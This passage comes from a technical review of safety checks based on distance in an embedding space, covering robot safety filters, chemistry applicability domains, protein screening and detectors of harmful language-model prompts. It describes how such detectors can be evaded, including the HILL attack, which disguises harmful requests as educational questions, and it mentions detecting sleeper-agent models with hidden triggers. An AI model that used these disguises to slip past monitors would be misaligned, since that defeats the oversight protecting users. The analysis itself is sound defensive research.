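| Valid formula, norm set too low (2.5 instead of 10) | 1,338 |

A wrong norm led to violations in 13% of runs, although the nominal maximum was 1%. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a reliable limit on this norm from practical knowledge. Setting the limit very high may make the intervals too wide for the algorithm to try anything new.

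Their alternative, LoSBO, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If a measurement gives a hazard of y and the noise is never larger than E, then

h(x) ≤ y + E + L · d(x, tested option).

With y = 0.1, E = 0.05, L = 2 and a limit of 0.5, the safe radius is 0.175. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct, but there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues prefer these assumptions because an engineer can interpret them as limits on sensitivity and measurement error.

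*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the Lipschitz constant L. It accepts an option if the Gaussian process's confidence interval for that option lies on the safe side of the limit. This still assumes smoothness, because a Gaussian process requires an assumption about how quickly the function can vary before it can be used to estimate the safety of untested options.

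### Robots that treat unfamiliar futures as failures

Robot designers often don't know L and can't test every option. Some use a *world model*, a generative model that predicts what a robot will observe after an action. It encodes camera images as embeddings, which roboticists call latents, and predicts the next embedding from the current one and the proposed action. A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to judge whether an action is safe before the robot carries it out.

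In one such filter, LatentSafe, a classifier learns from recorded failures which embeddings represent failure. A second network estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure after the proposed action if it then acted as safely as possible. If it could not, the filter substitutes a fallback action.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that when a simulated car entered a dangerous region missing from the training data, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The safety filter then used this impossible prediction to judge the action.

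Their own filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next embedding. The networks tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If ℓ(z) is the classifier's safety margin for an imagined embedding z and u is the amount of disagreement, the filter uses the combined margin

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure, so the filter avoids futures that look dangerous and futures whose disagreement exceeds ε. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, which uses held-out recordings to limit how often familiar transitions exceed it.

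They compared this disagreement with density scores in a simulation of a car.

| Unfamiliarity score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the imagined embedding | 99% | 56% |
| Density of the embedding and action together | 98% | 87% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 93% | 95% |

The position of the imagined embedding was a poor guide because a world model often predicts a familiar-looking outcome for an unfamiliar situation. The training data in this test covered only safe driving, so unfamiliar situations were, by design, nearly the same as unsafe ones. This favoured all three scores.

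### The cost in refused actions

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data included successes and failures. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
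| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Unfamiliarity, trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Known failures and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding disagreement to the known failures reduced the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions. Some of those actions would have caused failures and others were harmless, so the 37.7% replacement rate is not a false positive rate. The last filter had slightly fewer failures, but it reacted to ordinary randomness in the task, and 28% of its runs timed out.

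The filter trained on successes alone is the closest equivalent to a rule that passes only what resembles known-safe examples. It prevented about a third of the failures that occurred without a filter. UNISafe, which also had examples of failure, prevented about half.

Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than LatentSafe did. Most of the ways a tower can fall were missing from the training data, so a list of known failures could not have covered them.

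Disagreement among predictors can fail to reveal danger when they all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area to a driving simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The predictors still agreed, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of what the robot then observes. When recent errors are large, it checks a wider range of embeddings around the next prediction and rates the action by the least safe of them. This filter intervened in time, but it needs the results of earlier actions, which aren't available when checking a single finished reply or image.

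The number of safe actions a filter has to refuse also depends on its encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, divide the space of embeddings and actions into cells and record which cells contain harmful actions. They define *overlap* as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one harmful action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded harmful actions must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. Suppose the records look like this:

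| Cell | Safe actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 40 |

The overlap is 40%, because the filter has to refuse all 400 safe actions in cells B and C. Most of these refusals are needed only to block the two harmful actions in B. If the developer allows those two, the filter refuses only 10% of the safe actions.

Overlap is useful for comparing encoders but not as an absolute measure, because it falls to zero if the cells are small enough to contain one action each. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three designs with the same nominal limit on accepted harmful actions. One trained a separate encoder on safety labels, another used the labels to train a classifier on top of an existing world model, and the third used them to help train the world model itself. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused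 the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it.

A separate encoder can recover only what the camera or other sensors recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a robot can act unsafely when its embeddings lack a feature that determines whether an action is dangerous.

### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

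Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how many of a network's errors it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. A network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. For example, an image classifier was correct on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and on 80.4% of slightly brightened ones. A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar inputs would reject all the brightened pictures, discarding about four correct answers for every wrong one.

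They also used 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures and two networks to calculate how many of the networks' errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch. The detector did best on pictures of objects outside the network's list of classes, because the network's answer to such a picture is always wrong. Even then, in at least half of the tests, it missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also misclassified familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or altered to deceive the network.

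A detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss a larger share of a network's errors if unfamiliar pictures were rare. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of 10,000 familiar pictures and all of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch only 100 of the 600 errors.

Other researchers have adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

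The main reply is that unfamiliarity is sometimes the only signal available. Guérin and colleagues could easily count a network's errors because their pictures were labelled, but nobody has such labels for a kind of harm that has not yet occurred. Their argument doesn't rule out using unfamiliarity in that case. They note that developers can use most detectors of unfamiliar inputs unchanged to look for errors, and they fit their own monitors without examples of unsafe inputs. Seo and colleagues use unfamiliarity as a warning and judge the filter by how often the robot failed.

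A harmful output is a generator's equivalent of an error. Developers can apply Guérin and colleagues' standard by having people label samples of both the outputs a check blocks and the outputs it passes. If they labelled only the blocked outputs, they could measure false alarms but would miss every harmful output that looks familiar.

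## Molecules and proteins: position checked in the laboratory

Chemistry offers a direct test of how well position predicts a property, because a laboratory can measure without an encoder how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, whereas two reviewers can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Chemists have also long used position to decide when to trust a prediction about a new molecule.

### The applicability domain

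A *quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model* predicts a property of a molecule from its structure. The property is often potency, meaning how little of the substance is needed to affect a target protein. The model learns from molecules that chemists have already measured, and its *applicability domain* is the region in which users trust its predictions. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, an article by the drug-discovery company Variational AI, describes this region as the area around compounds with measured potencies. Chemists trust a model to interpolate between those compounds but not to extrapolate far beyond them.

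*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues), a set of benchmarks for predicting the properties of unfamiliar molecules, likewise notes that machine learning models perform poorly outside their training distribution. But avoiding unfamiliar molecules in drug discovery would exclude most of the drug-like molecules that chemists could make, because they are far from any measured compound.

Chemists can apply the same kind of distance threshold as a safety check, but here it indicates whether the developer can trust the prediction for a molecule, not whether the molecule is safe. Falling outside the domain is no reason to think a molecule dangerous, and a trustworthy prediction for a molecule inside the domain may be that it is poisonous.

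### Distance as an estimate of error

Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, tested whether distance inside a network can predict the size of its errors. They worked with metal complexes, in which other atoms or molecules surround a metal atom. The network predicted the energy difference between two arrangements of a complex's electrons. The researchers trained it on 1,901 complexes and tested it on 116 others, chosen from a database of experimentally characterised structures because they differed from the training examples. They checked the predictions against quantum-mechanical calculations rather than laboratory measurements, but those calculations did not depend on the network's embeddings.

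The mean error was 1.5 kilocalories per mole on the training complexes and 8.6 on the new ones. Among the new complexes, the error was 1.5 or less for 24 and above 20 for 12. Rejecting every prediction about the new complexes would therefore have discarded many accurate ones.

To separate the good predictions from the bad, Janet and colleagues did the following.

1. Take the 200 numbers in the network's last hidden layer as the embedding of each complex.
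2. Compute the distance from a new complex to the closest training complexes in this *latent space*.
3. Accept the network's prediction only if the distance is below a cut-off.

Tightening the cut-off lowered the error almost steadily. The mean error was below 6 for the closest 76 complexes and about 3 for the closest 30 or so. With distance measured instead between the 155 chemical descriptors that the network takes as input, the mean error was below 6 for only the closest 64 complexes, and no cut-off brought it below 5.

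Latent distance probably did better because the network's last layer had been trained to predict this particular energy. Differences that do not affect the prediction have little influence on distance in that layer. The film positions in the SafeOpt test had a similar advantage, which a general-purpose encoder lacks.

A latent distance is not in units of energy, so Janet and colleagues converted it into an expected error. They assumed that the error at distance d follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

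σ₁² + d·σ₂²,

and chose σ₁ and σ₂ to fit about 20 of the new complexes. The actual error was within one standard deviation for 77% of the complexes. They compared this with an ensemble of ten networks, whose disagreement also serves as an estimate of error, and found only 44% of the errors within one standard deviation of it. Some of the advantage probably comes from the fitting step, which adjusted the latent distances to the new complexes. The two measures correlated with the size of the errors about equally well.

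Latent distance had a clearer advantage over ensemble disagreement when only small errors were acceptable. In a second test, a network trained on 6,614 small organic molecules predicted an energy for 127,000 others. With the mean error held at 3.5 kilocalories per mole, a cut-off on latent distance accepted more than 4,200 predictions, while a cut-off on ensemble disagreement accepted 74. Even the latent-distance cut-off rejected about 97% of the predictions to reach that accuracy.

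A short distance did not guarantee a small error either. For one manganese complex, the network predicted −45.5 and the calculation gave −77.4, an error of about 32. The standard deviation derived from latent distance was 9.4, near the bottom of its range of 8 to 24, and the ensemble's was 2.5. A check based on either measure would have rated this prediction among the more trustworthy.

Janet and colleagues also found that the complexes a cut-off would reject were useful as training data. Leaving out the ten with the most uncertain predictions reduced the mean error from 8.6 to 7.7, but adding them to the training data and retraining the network reduced it to 7.1. An unfamiliar sample is often the most informative one to measure, so a developer who blocks it without examining it loses that information.

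### Familiarity measured by reconstruction

A developer can also estimate familiarity without measuring distance to stored examples. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2026) trains a joint model that predicts a molecule's activity and reconstructs the molecule. Its *unfamiliarity* score is based on how well the model reconstructs the molecule. A network learns to rebuild the kinds of molecule it trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a molecule is unlike them.

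Across more than 30 datasets of biological activity, unfamiliarity identified out-of-distribution molecules and reliably predicted how well the activity classifier performed. The researchers then used it to choose molecules for laboratory tests against two kinases, members of an enzyme family that many cancer drugs block. They found seven compounds with low micromolar potency, which is usually enough for a starting point but not for a finished drug.

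The seven compounds had limited similarity to the training molecules, so a strict cut-off on structural similarity could have excluded them. This is good evidence that a molecule can be new in structure and still suit the model. The tests measured whether the compounds acted on the kinases as intended, so they provide no evidence about hazard.

### An unreliable forecast and a harmful molecule

In both studies, the scores predicted how far to trust a forecast. Suppose a model forecasts toxicity on a scale where values above 10 are harmful, and its errors follow Janet and colleagues' formula with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2. At distance 0 the standard deviation is 1. At distance 2 the variance is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The chance that a molecule is harmful is then:

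| Forecast toxicity | At distance 0 | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 84% |

Moving farther from the known molecules makes harm more likely when the forecast is 7 and less likely when it is 13. In both rows, the chance of harm moves towards 50%, because distance only makes the forecast less certain. A check based on distance alone cannot distinguish the two rows.

Someone who generates new molecules therefore needs to predict their toxicity as well as measure their distance from known molecules. It is reasonable to keep nearby molecules with low predicted toxicity as candidates and to reject nearby ones with high predicted toxicity. For distant molecules, neither decision has much support until someone measures their toxicity.

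The calculation assumes that errors average zero at every distance. This assumption could fail for a toxicity model if unfamiliar molecules cause harm in a way that none of its training examples did. The model would then tend to underestimate their toxicity, and distance would be associated with harm after all. The developer would have to take measurements of unfamiliar molecules to discover this, because it could not be detected from the distances alone.

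### Activity cliffs

Janet and colleagues warn that their method may have trouble with highly discontinuous properties, and biological activity is often discontinuous. One example is an *activity cliff*, a pair of molecules with very similar structures but very different potency against the same target.

A small chemical change can make a drug much safer. The hay fever drug terfenadine could block a potassium channel in the heart and cause dangerous rhythms, so its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in the late 1990s. Its replacement, fexofenadine, has an acid group where terfenadine has a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens). Fexofenadine still blocks the histamine receptor involved in hay fever but has very little effect on the heart channel.

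The two drugs therefore have similar effects on the histamine receptor but very different effects on the heart. An encoder that gives them similar embeddings helps predict the first effect but is misleading for the second. In the earlier smoothness condition, L can be small for one property and very large for another, even for the same molecules and embeddings.

Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, measured how badly models do on molecules that form activity cliffs. They collected 35,632 molecules with measured effects on 30 protein targets. They counted two molecules as a cliff if they were at least 90% similar by any of three structural measures and differed at least tenfold in potency. Depending on the target, 7% to 52% of the molecules belonged to a cliff.

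All 24 methods tested did poorly on the cliff molecules. The method that did best on average, a support vector machine using molecular fingerprints, had an error on cliff molecules 0.094 log units above its error on all test molecules. One log unit is a factor of ten, so this is only a factor of about 1.2. For JAK1, a protein with few cliff molecules, the gap was 0.39 log units, or a factor of about 2.5. Across the methods based on hand-designed descriptors, the gap reached 0.54 log units, a factor of 3.5.

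The small average gap counts in the models' favour. For targets with more than about 1,000 training molecules, the methods with the lowest errors overall also tended to have the lowest errors on cliffs, so more data helps. However, the comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because the error on all test molecules includes the error on cliff molecules, which narrows the gap. Van Tilborg and colleagues also removed molecules that had different recorded structures but identical fingerprints, to avoid database errors in three-dimensional arrangement. This removed about 10% of the molecules, including any mirror-image pairs that a fingerprint cannot distinguish.

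An average can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. If 7% of molecules are on cliffs, a model can be wrong about most of them and still have a low overall error.

### When the closest examples have the opposite label

In *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles*, Abe, Miyao and Bajorath (2026) designed a harsher test of nearness. They used laboratory results for 105,059 compounds in 171 assays, each recording whether a compound was active against a particular target. They grouped the compounds into series whose members share a core and differ at one site. For each series containing both active and inactive compounds, they put all the active ones in the training data and all the inactive ones in the test data, or the reverse.

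Every test compound had close relatives in the training data, all with the opposite label. Models that used structural fingerprints mostly did worse than guessing, because they correctly matched each compound to its relatives and then predicted the relatives' label. A position check would pass the toxic mirror image of a medicine for the same reason.

Abe and colleagues chose this arrangement to be difficult, and real data are rarely so one-sided. When they kept each series together in either the training or the test data, the models' median accuracy was around 60%, where 50% is chance. An earlier study of 100 groups of compounds found a similar accuracy for predicting which pairs form cliffs. Other studies had reported 80% or more, but their training and test pairs often shared compounds, so the models could succeed by memorising them.

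Earlier surveys that Abe and colleagues cite found that about 20% of compounds take part in cliffs. Any such figure depends on how the researcher measures similarity. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) counted the cliffs in a single dataset using several combinations of embedding and similarity measure:

| Embedding and similarity measure | Cliff pairs |
|---|---|
| Morgan fingerprints, Tanimoto | 142 |
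| CheMeleon, cosine | 752 |
| RDKit fingerprints, Dice | 7,903 |

The molecules and their measured potencies were the same in every row, but the largest cliff count is about 55 times the smallest, so whether a pair of molecules counts as a cliff depends partly on the embedding. A developer who finds few cliffs with one encoder can't conclude that the chemical space is smooth, because the encoder may place the relevant molecules slightly too far apart to count or fail to distinguish them. Of the combinations tested, only MolFormer embeddings compared by cosine similarity could detect cliffs between mirror-image molecules.

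### Learned embeddings and cliffs

Training an encoder on the property of interest made Janet and colleagues' distances more useful, but it does not reliably separate cliff pairs, which are similar molecules with very different activity. *GraphCliff* (2025) examined cliff pairs made up of a training molecule and a test molecule. Their similarity ranged from about 0.3 to 1 with conventional fingerprints, but was mostly between 0.9 and 1 with two learned encoders.

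*GraphCliff* identifies a more serious cause than a change of scale. Training a network to predict potency encourages smooth embeddings that place similar molecules close together, and the training does not directly reward the network for separating the two molecules in a cliff pair.

*Contrastive* training adds such a reward. It compares an "anchor" molecule with one of similar potency and one of very different potency. The network is penalised unless it places the molecule of different potency farther from the anchor than the similar one, by some margin. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, compared several versions of this method on the 30 targets that van Tilborg and colleagues had used.

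For one target, distance between the embeddings of the cliff molecules in the test data had no correlation with potency after ordinary training, but a relatively strong one after some versions of contrastive training. Even so, the networks' predictions of potency did not clearly improve. The best contrastive version had an average error of 0.762 log units on cliff molecules, a factor of nearly six, and which version did best varied greatly from target to target.

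A likely explanation is that contrastive training mostly rearranged information the networks already had. The rearrangement could still help a position check, which depends on how the embeddings are arranged. But the correlation comes from a two-dimensional plot for one target. The training also required measured potencies for that target, so a developer who has no measurements of a particular harm cannot arrange the embeddings around it.

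Training on large general collections of molecules has also had uneven results. Lin and colleagues tested several pretrained models on the cliff datasets using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Uni-Mol reached 0.75 for one target and 0.31 for another. Their own model, which combines several kinds of molecular representation, reached 0.78 and 0.64 on the same targets.

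Developers can also decide which molecules to measure next by looking for cliffs. *Improving hit discovery by integrating activity cliff sensitivity into active learning* trains a module to score how likely molecules are to be involved in cliffs, and uses the scores to select molecules for the next round of training. Interpolation is likely to fail near cliffs, which may be close to familiar molecules, so measuring only distant molecules would miss them.

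### Positions based on measured effects

A compound's coordinates can come from its activity in assays instead of its structure. Abe and colleagues also described each compound by whether it had been active in 121 of the assays, then predicted its activity in each of the other 50. In this space, two compounds are close if they have had similar effects, however different their structures are.

In the hard test, where structural relatives had the opposite label, this description did slightly better than chance, with a median accuracy of about 55%. Accuracy was 70% or more for some assays, including 82% for one on an enzyme called SENP7. One of the 121 assays had tested the compounds on a closely related enzyme, and it contributed far more to the predictions than any other.

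The same pattern held for the 13 assays with the best predictions. Keeping only the ten most similar of the 121 assays preserved accuracy, while keeping ten random ones reduced it to chance. Copying each compound's result from the single most similar assay worked almost as well as the machine learning models, but failed for three of the 13.

Measured effects therefore helped only when at least one of them was closely related to the effect in question. Even a large set of general measurements is likely to be a weak guide to a harm that involves a different biological mechanism. A newly generated molecule also has no measured effects until someone makes and tests it, so a developer can't use the method before then, when they would most like to.

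### Proteins and function-based screening

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and generative models can propose chains that do not occur in nature. One established safeguard is to compare a proposed sequence with those of known hazards and send close matches to an expert. This is a version of the rule that blocks anything near known-harmful examples.

Similarity to known hazards is useful evidence, because related proteins often have related functions, but it is an incomplete guide. Lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white, and alpha-lactalbumin, a protein in milk, have recognisably related sequences and nearly the same shape, but lysozyme breaks down the walls of bacteria and alpha-lactalbumin helps to make lactose. Proteins with unrelated sequences and overall shapes can also work in the same way. Chymotrypsin, a human digestive enzyme, and subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme used in laundry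 detergents, for example, cut other proteins by the same chemical mechanism.

A check based only on similarity can flag a harmless relative of a hazardous protein, and it cannot assess a protein that resembles nothing on its list of hazardous proteins. *Function-based screening* also tries to predict what the protein would do. It may use the sequence, a predicted three-dimensional structure, or features that biologists associate with particular activities. A reviewer can then consider the predicted function alongside the similarity score.

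Such a prediction comes from a property model, so it has an applicability domain too. It is likely to be most reliable for proteins whose relatives biologists have already studied, and less reliable for the novel designs that make function-based screening attractive. Measuring the protein's function could check the prediction, but producing a protein suspected of a hazardous function is itself risky.

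## Judging text by its distance from known-safe text

A laboratory can measure what a protein does, but for text the closest equivalent is asking people whether it is harmful. Researchers have collected enough of these judgements to test position checks on a large scale. Trust The Typical compares new text with about 40,000 harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on 18 benchmarks and reported better results than existing guard models on most of them. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a much simpler score on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts and found that it barely worked. The two results are compatible because, in most of Ganguly and colleagues' tests, the harmful text also differed from the harmless text in topic, style and source.

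### The argument that harmful text is unusual

Trust The Typical depends on the assumption that harmless requests, however varied their subjects, occupy a concentrated region of embedding space, and that an attack must therefore depart from ordinary language. A detector can learn this region from relatively few examples, as the AUROC had already levelled off at about 0.9 with 1,000 harmless prompts.

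As evidence for the concentrated region, Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training language models. The embeddings' distances from their mean closely matched those of samples from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian. But a harmful text can lie at the same distance from the mean in a different direction. Distance from the mean separated the Alpaca prompts from 2,000 toxic texts with an AUROC of only 0.733, compared with 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

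Ganguly and colleagues also prove that their measures respond to differences between two sets of text. As the reference set grows, the average precision of harmless texts (the share that fall inside at least one reference text's ball) approaches 1, and that of harmful texts approaches 1 − α, where α is the share of harmful texts outside the region that harmless ones can occupy. If α is 0.3, the averages approach 1 and 0.7, so a developer with enough texts can tell that the two sets differ. But the other 70% of harmful texts lie inside the region, where precision cannot distinguish them from harmless ones. The proof applies to any two sets of text, so it would hold equally well for harmless tweets and harmless recipes.

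### Results from nearly perfect to near chance

The table shows results for the version of Trust The Typical that uses a one-class support vector machine. OffensEval and Civil Comments contain offensive or toxic posts, and the other benchmarks contain harmful requests to a language model. The last two columns give the AUROC of two plain distance scores on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
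|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.803 | 0.726 |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.800 | 0.623 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.560 | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.450 | 0.229 |

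The system did best on offensive posts and worst on two of the request collections. In contrast, DuoGuard, a guard model, had a lower AUROC on OffensEval (0.827) than on BeaverTails and XSTest, where it scored about 0.85 and 0.84.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the false positive rate at 95% recall, but their figures seem to give the share of harmful prompts that pass when 95% of safe prompts pass. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, they reported 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, they reported 25.17%, which is 151 out of 600 but again not a whole number of safe prompts. The 58.5% for HarmBench would then mean that the check passes 58.5% of the harmful requests when it accepts 95% of the safe ones, which is a recall of 41.5% at a false positive rate of 5%. The AUROC is the same under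 either definition.

The comparison with guard models also exaggerates the difference in FPR@95. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", which Ganguly and colleagues converted into a few fixed scores, such as 0.9 for safe and 0.1 for unsafe. With so few scores, the only threshold that meets the 95% target often gives an FPR@95 of 100%. When they instead used the probability that Llama Guard assigned to "safe", its FPR@95 on one collection of hate speech fell from 100% to 66%. Trust The Typical still did much better on that collection, at 3.5%.

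### What the rest of the batch contributes

The plain distance scores are the most direct test of the claim that harmful requests are unusual, and they mostly contradict it. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of the six collections of requests, and nearest-neighbour distance on four. In those cases, a harmful request usually scored as more typical than a new harmless prompt. This may be because many harmful requests are short, plainly worded instructions, like much of the reference set.

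Trust The Typical must therefore use something besides distance from the reference set to reach 0.958 on AdvBench. It may flag texts with unusually many reference neighbours as well as those with unusually few, as Forte does. Another possibility is that its recall and coverage measures depend on the rest of the batch.

When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage from the system, FPR@95 rose from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval and from 1.1% to 34.9% on XSafety, a multilingual collection of harmful prompts. (The full system did better in this test than in the main results.) Much of the system's accuracy on these benchmarks thus depends on which other texts are submitted alongside the one being judged.

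This is a problem because a real service receives mostly harmless prompts. Coverage is 0 when a new text's k closest neighbours, among both new and reference texts, are all new. Suppose k is 5 and there are as many new texts as reference texts. If both sets have the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to come from either, so the chance that all five are new is (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%.

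Suppose harmful text is five times as dense as harmless text in some region. If every new text is harmful, each neighbour there is new with probability 5/6, and coverage is 0 for (5/6)⁵, or 40%, of the texts. If only 1% of the new texts are harmful, the new texts as a whole are 1.04 times as dense there as the reference texts, and coverage is 0 for 3.4% of the texts, close to the 3.1% for harmless text. Coverage can therefore reveal a large number of similar attacks, but it is almost no help in detecting a single one.

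Recall also depends on batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that an ordinary text has an expected recall of k/n, where n is the number of new texts. With k = 5, this is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 and 15.6% in a batch of 32, so a developer would have to fit the detector to the batch size it will be used on.

The monitor stores each reply as the language model writes it, embeds the replies that have grown enough since their last check, and stops any that it flags. The test of this monitoring used batches of 32 and OPT-125M, a very small language model. It measured only running time, not how many harmful replies the monitor stopped or how many harmless ones it interrupted.

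Results also depended on the encoder. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger embedding models, of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Trust The Typical still performed much better than other distance methods, but with either model its AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to about 0.90, and its FPR@95 rose from 2% to about 40%. A larger encoder may keep more of what distinguishes harmful text, but it doesn't necessarily group harmless text more tightly.

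### Topic, style and source

In most of these tests, the harmful texts came from one collection and the harmless ones from others. The harmless texts were mainly instructions and conversations written for assistants, while OffensEval consists of tweets. A detector that recognised only whether a text was a tweet would have a perfect AUROC when separating harmful tweets from harmless instructions, but would do no better than guessing when all the texts were tweets. Comparing OffensEval's offensive tweets with the ones its annotators labelled as inoffensive would have been a better control.

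The results for Mahalanobis distance suggest that the source of the harmless texts matters. The method scored 0.944 when all the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but between 0.623 and 0.726 on the six toxicity benchmarks, where the harmless texts came from several collections. The comparison is rough because the toxic texts were not exactly the same. Still, texts from a single collection probably have a more uniform style, which makes any other text look unusual.

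The tests in specialised subjects and other languages have the same weakness. Trust The Typical had an AUROC of 0.995 for harmful prompts about computer code and 0.998 for those about human resources, but the tests compared these with general harmless prompts, not with harmless prompts on the same subjects. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly every method can distinguish mathematics problems from texts about cooking or philosophy, and a text about cooking is usually harmless.

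Across 14 languages, the AUROC for one collection of toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. A detector could produce this result by responding either to harm in every language or to the style of the collection. The test included no harmless translations, a kind of text that triggered many false alarms with Feng and colleagues' distance score.

A test on disguised requests is more encouraging. An attack called HILL rewrites a harmful request as a student's question, such as how a chemical reaction works. Trust The Typical separated 46 of these prompts from ordinary harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.978, so the polite, educational wording did not make them look typical. But HILL produced all 46, so they may share a recognisable form. Testing the detector on harmless questions rewritten the same way would show whether it was responding to the form or the harm.

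OR-Bench is a better control, because its harmless and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, and the harmless ones are meant to sound risky enough for a language model to refuse them. Trust The Typical had an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931, but Ganguly and colleagues had fitted it to 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself. The result shows that a detector can learn a difficult region when it has plenty of reviewed examples from it, but doesn't show whether a detector fitted to general prompts would handle such a region well.

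Their test on hh-rlhf, a collection in which people chose the better of two replies by an assistant, came closest to holding the topic fixed. They treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method, including the guard models, did much better than chance. The similarity between chosen and rejected replies was above 0.95, and some pairs differed by little more than a word.

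Ganguly and colleagues attribute this failure to the chosen replies, which contain a lot of profanity and other toxic material. Their objection is fair, and a preference for one reply over another also doesn't establish that either is harmful or harmless. The test therefore doesn't establish that the method fails on matched replies, but it gives no evidence that the method succeeds on them. An appendix also lists hh-rlhf as a source of the "safe" reference texts, in addition to the three named in the main text. If the appendix is right, the reference set was not entirely harmless.

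Kadadekar measured how far topic alone can raise a score by using only the embedding of a prompt to predict whether the reply was safe. On two large collections of labelled replies, the AUROC was between 0.679 and 0.731 for BeaverTails and between 0.741 and 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the encoder. Splitting the data so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets does not remove this effect, because different prompts on the same dangerous subject can still appear in both.

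A reply's topic can be legitimate evidence that it is harmful. If most harmful replies on a service concern weapons, a check that blocks every reply about weapons will catch many of them. But it will also block a safe refusal or a history lesson on the subject, and miss a harmful answer to an ordinary medical question. To measure this trade-off, a benchmark must have roughly the same mix of topics as the service, and roughly the same rate of harmful replies within each topic.

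### Safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts

To remove the effect of topic, Kadadekar compared replies to the same prompts. The score, similarity to a *safe prototype*, takes three steps.

1. Embed replies that people have labelled safe and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Average the embeddings and scale the result to length 1. This is the prototype.
3. Score a new reply by its cosine similarity to the prototype.

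Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed this score in 2025 as part of a detector for sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. In their tests, the triggered replies were on different topics from the safe ones.

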